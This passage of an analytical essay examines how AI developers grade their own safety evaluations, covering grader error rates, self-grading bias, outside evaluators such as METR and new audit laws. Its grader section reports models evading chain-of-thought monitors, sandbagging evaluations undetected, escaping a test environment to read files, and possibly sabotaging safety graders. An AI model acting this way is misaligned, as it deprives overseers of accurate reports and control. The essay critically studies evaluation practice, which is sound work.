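OpenAI does not reproduce the rubrics or the graded conversations in these sections either. Privacy may be one reason, since it modelled many of the conversations on difficult cases from real use. But privacy does not explain why OpenAI also omits the grader's name and error rates. Without the error rates, nobody outside the company can correct the scores for misses and false alarms.

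Both companies change their tests over time. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. It gave almost the same warning in an earlier card, where the main measure was the share of responses without disallowed output; the new measure also covers the model's actions. OpenAI puts older models through the same test as the new model and prints their new scores alongside, but it may have updated the older models since their launch. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score differs between two cards, a reader can't tell whether the grader, the prompts or the model changed.

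OpenAI handled one change better. On 22 September it reported updating some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, and added Astra's scores on the new versions in an appendix. Because Astra has scores on both versions, readers can see how much the change in the tests affected its results. On the same day OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with rubrics, because it had misconfigured the original run. OpenAI did not state in the change log whether the correction raised or lowered the scores.

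The choice of prompts can also favour a new model. OpenAI built its set of challenging conversations around cases that its models at the time handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, including 40 that both fail. The two models are equally safe, but on a test built from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 60%, even with a perfect grader. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for its fixed set of jailbreaks, calling the older models' lower refusal rates "expected" because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. For the challenging conversations, the effect on the comparison between Astra and Sol depends on which model supplied the failures.

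A developer can also publish a result and then decide not to rely on it. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on covert influence campaigns, the model scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons, but they would apply equally to a low score, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have set one aside too.

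In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised a similar problem about the next model's biology tests. He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but asked what kind of number would have triggered it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is clearer in one respect, because it lists the tests used to assess each capability level separately from "additional informational assessments". Readers can see which results counted, if OpenAI sorted the tests before it saw the scores.

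### Anthropic's advice and its own practice

On 13 November 2026, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic published its advice on safety evaluations. It warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and noted that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

Anthropic gives more specific guidance to outside researchers who apply to a $5 million grant programme on AI and users' wellbeing. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks them to calibrate graders against human experts' labels and report the agreement, consider scoring with a different model from the ones they test, read a sample of transcripts by hand, and release enough code and data for others to reproduce the results. It lists "Circular AI-as-judge", which it defines as a model grading itself or related models, as a common fault.

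Anthropic's own safety tests have that fault whenever a Claude model grades Claude's responses. The guidance only asks researchers to "consider" a different model, and Anthropic partly makes up for this with human review and a strict rubric. But a strict rubric does not show how the grader scores models from its own family. In *CAREBench*, the judges graded models from their own family somewhat more leniently even though all had the same instructions.

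The guidance also suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. Anthropic's influence-campaign test has 160 conversations but only 16 scenarios. Conversations that share a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 160 conversations carry about as much information as 29 unrelated ones:

160 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 29

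Anthropic's guidance for wellbeing tests asks for varied prompts so that they represent real use. The same reason applies to tests on influence campaigns, though the guidance doesn't cover them, so Anthropic is not breaking its own rule.

Anthropic has a better excuse for withholding some of its data than for withholding a figure for its grader's agreement with human labels. A public list of successful harmful requests would help people who want to misuse the model, and developers might accidentally train later models on it. Publishing the agreement figure carries neither risk, and Anthropic asks outsiders to report that figure more plainly than any other item.

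### The case for grading in-house

Developers need fast graders. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 three weeks later and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and also tested intermediate versions. If two people each spent a minute on every response in a test of 10,000, the reading would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks for one person. A large company could do that for one test, but not for every test of every version.

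A developer can also build graders into its product. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse. After each response, Claude is given a short instruction to report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

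On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger Anthropic classifier flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two of Anthropic's own systems. A harmful conversation that neither system flags does not count as a miss, so self-assessment may catch less than 78% of all harmful conversations.

A grader that works well for monitoring may also be unsuitable for estimating a rate to publish. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. With Zhang and colleagues' error rates, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and 9,990 harmless ones. The false alarms are tolerable in monitoring because reviewers can start with the most urgent flags. But a developer that published the share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would report 1.08% when the true rate was 0.1%.

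Developers' expertise is another reason to keep grading in-house. In advice to outside evaluators, OpenAI points out that the harness, the software that gives a model tools and lets it retry failed steps, can determine whether a capability shows up in a test. An outsider with a poor harness could therefore conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. A skilled developer is more likely to find dangerous capabilities in its own model, an unflattering result, provided that it makes a full effort.

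Anthropic also argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot make everything public, because some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Its solution is to give selected outsiders deep access and have them publish their conclusions.

These are strong arguments for using AI graders and for keeping some material private, but weaker arguments against an outside check. In about 17 hours, two people could read 500 responses that the grader had passed. An evaluator with access to the transcripts could also run a separate grader as quickly as the developer runs its own.

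### Models that graders find harder to judge

A grader's accuracy can fall when the model it grades becomes more capable, as Li found for software agents. This makes two results in the GPT-6 Astra card difficult to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and less likely to put incriminating information there.

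If the flags came from a monitor that reads this reasoning, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, some of the drop could come from missed cases. Suppose each model seriously misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's. Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor, and that its other alignment tests also favour Astra. The improvement may well be real, but a reader would need the monitor's miss rate for each model to estimate its size.

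Training can make this problem worse. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 60 of them in its reasoning. If the developer penalises it for mentioning them, it may still take 100 but mention only 20. A grader that read only the reasoning would record a two-thirds drop in shortcuts, although the model took just as many as before.

Models also help with safety research, which can include building the graders. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It also sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI asked it to carry out sabotage tasks.

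Poor work on a grader is particularly hard to notice. If a model writes a faulty coding tool, the tool usually crashes or produces wrong results that somebody complains about, but a faulty safety grader can make the tested model look safer. If the tested model is unsafe 5% of the time, a grader that misses 30% of unsafe responses gives a measured rate of 3.5%, and one that misses 50% gives 2.5%, leaving false alarms aside. Comparing the grader with human labels would expose the problem, unless the model that wrote the grader had also selected or written the labelled examples.

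OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors in its tests, so the results do not show that Astra has sabotaged any grader. Outside researchers are studying the same risk. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes simulations of how models might behave when they assist with safety research inside a developer. The institute has tested Anthropic's models in a continuing collaboration.

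### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

As far as the cards' descriptions show, no outsiders have regraded the transcripts behind any of the scores in the table. The closest thing to an independent second estimate is for a different measurement, how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this speedup because a developer whose models improve much faster may have less time to find and fix their faults.

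METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has questioned the evidence behind this measurement before. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research because it could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the automated tests had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to about 17% of similar staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The respondents were also assessing a risk posed by their own employer.

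Anthropic announced an updated threshold for automated AI research in its August *Risk Report* (2026). On 1 September it wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that the model's ability to accelerate research was "in line with current trends" and that METR's outside testing was consistent with its assessment. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. Mowshowitz gives the estimate as about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3 times.

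In a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. This does not necessarily contradict the September card, because outside tests of one model can show what that model can do, but measuring how fast the company's research as a whole is progressing requires internal data. The episode suggests that an evaluator's access matters at least as much as its independence.

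Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion but can't reproduce it. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but in the United States a regulator, the PCAOB, inspects samples of them, as it did with KPMG's. No regulator yet inspects the working papers of AI evaluators.

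Anthropic released its next model four days after METR's estimate (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz objected that the system card did not treat the research threshold as triggered. On 10 November, the day after the release, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies to both observed and expected speed-ups.

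The order of events makes it plausible that METR's work influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not say so. In the reason it gave for changing its classification, the company did not agree that its earlier measurement had been wrong.

### Access, money and independence

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early discussions with the AI platform Hugging Face. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on one partner, but unlike a nonprofit such as METR, it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

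Rules about shares and fees cover only part of the problem. Anthropic chose METR, decides what METR's team can see, and could end the arrangement. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access may soften its criticism, much as an auditor may go easy on a client that can replace it. METR's report is evidence against this concern, because METR published an unwelcome estimate three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. But one report can't show what an evaluator would do if a developer threatened to withdraw access.

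In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a news report for the US broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science. The scientific questions matter even when an evaluator has no conflict of interest, because two graders with the same blind spot will agree on the same wrong answer.

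Most outside testing looks for new failures rather than regrading the developer's results. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic ran the majority of evaluations itself and had external evaluators test various versions of the model, including some without harmlessness training. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks, to test whether instructions hidden in web pages or documents could mislead Astra. This testing is valuable, but it did not measure how many failures the developers' graders had missed.

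Anthropic also had Claude review its August risk report and its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1. A model can find gaps in an argument quickly, and publishing its comments lets readers check them. But Anthropic trained the model that reviews its work.

### What a better score is worth

Safety results affect when a developer can release a model, which customers will buy it and how regulators treat the company. Anthropic has also had a public share price since 19 November 2026. If investors' reaction to a safety result moved the share price of a listed developer worth $1 trillion by just 1%, the company's market value would change by $10 billion.

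Nobody can yet say how strongly the share price responds to safety scores, because the shares have traded for little more than two weeks. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, a listing increases bias by giving managers and employees who own shares a larger stake in a favourable report. But it also discourages bias by increasing the penalty for exaggeration, since US law makes a company liable for material misstatements in the documents it uses to sell its shares. A developer might therefore be more careful in a securities filing than in a system card, and it may not be a coincidence that Anthropic announced its threshold decision in a filing nine days before the shares began trading.

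It is also unclear which result benefits the company. A low rate of harmful responses is good news for everyone. A high estimate of AI-accelerated research triggers safety obligations, but it may also impress investors who hope for rapid progress. METR found that Anthropic's August report erred on the low side, which is more consistent with wanting to avoid the obligations than with wanting to impress investors. But the error is equally consistent with an honest underestimate made while progress was speeding up.

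Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers and have similar reasons to want good scores. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing, so a single model's safety results probably matter less to Alphabet's share price than to Anthropic's.

### Audit deadlines and laws

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

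The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. An audit of internal controls usually tests whether a company follows its own procedures. A developer could pass such an audit by using its approved grader on the approved prompts and recording the results correctly, even if the grader missed half of the unsafe responses. Auditors of fair values have had the same difficulty when they reviewed a firm's process without making their own estimate. The standards would do more to make safety scores trustworthy if they required auditors to have a sample of transcripts labelled independently.

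Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public if they describe and justify the redactions. The law does not require an independent audit, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

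The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. The code calls for rigorous, reproducible evaluations. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The detailed report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can see more than the public does. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, so exaggeration could cost a company far more than under the California law.

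Both laws focus on extreme harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage through a single incident. The EU code concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. Many scores in a system card concern more ordinary harms, such as advice on illegal drugs or eating disorders. Neither law requires a developer to have an outsider check the grader for these harms.
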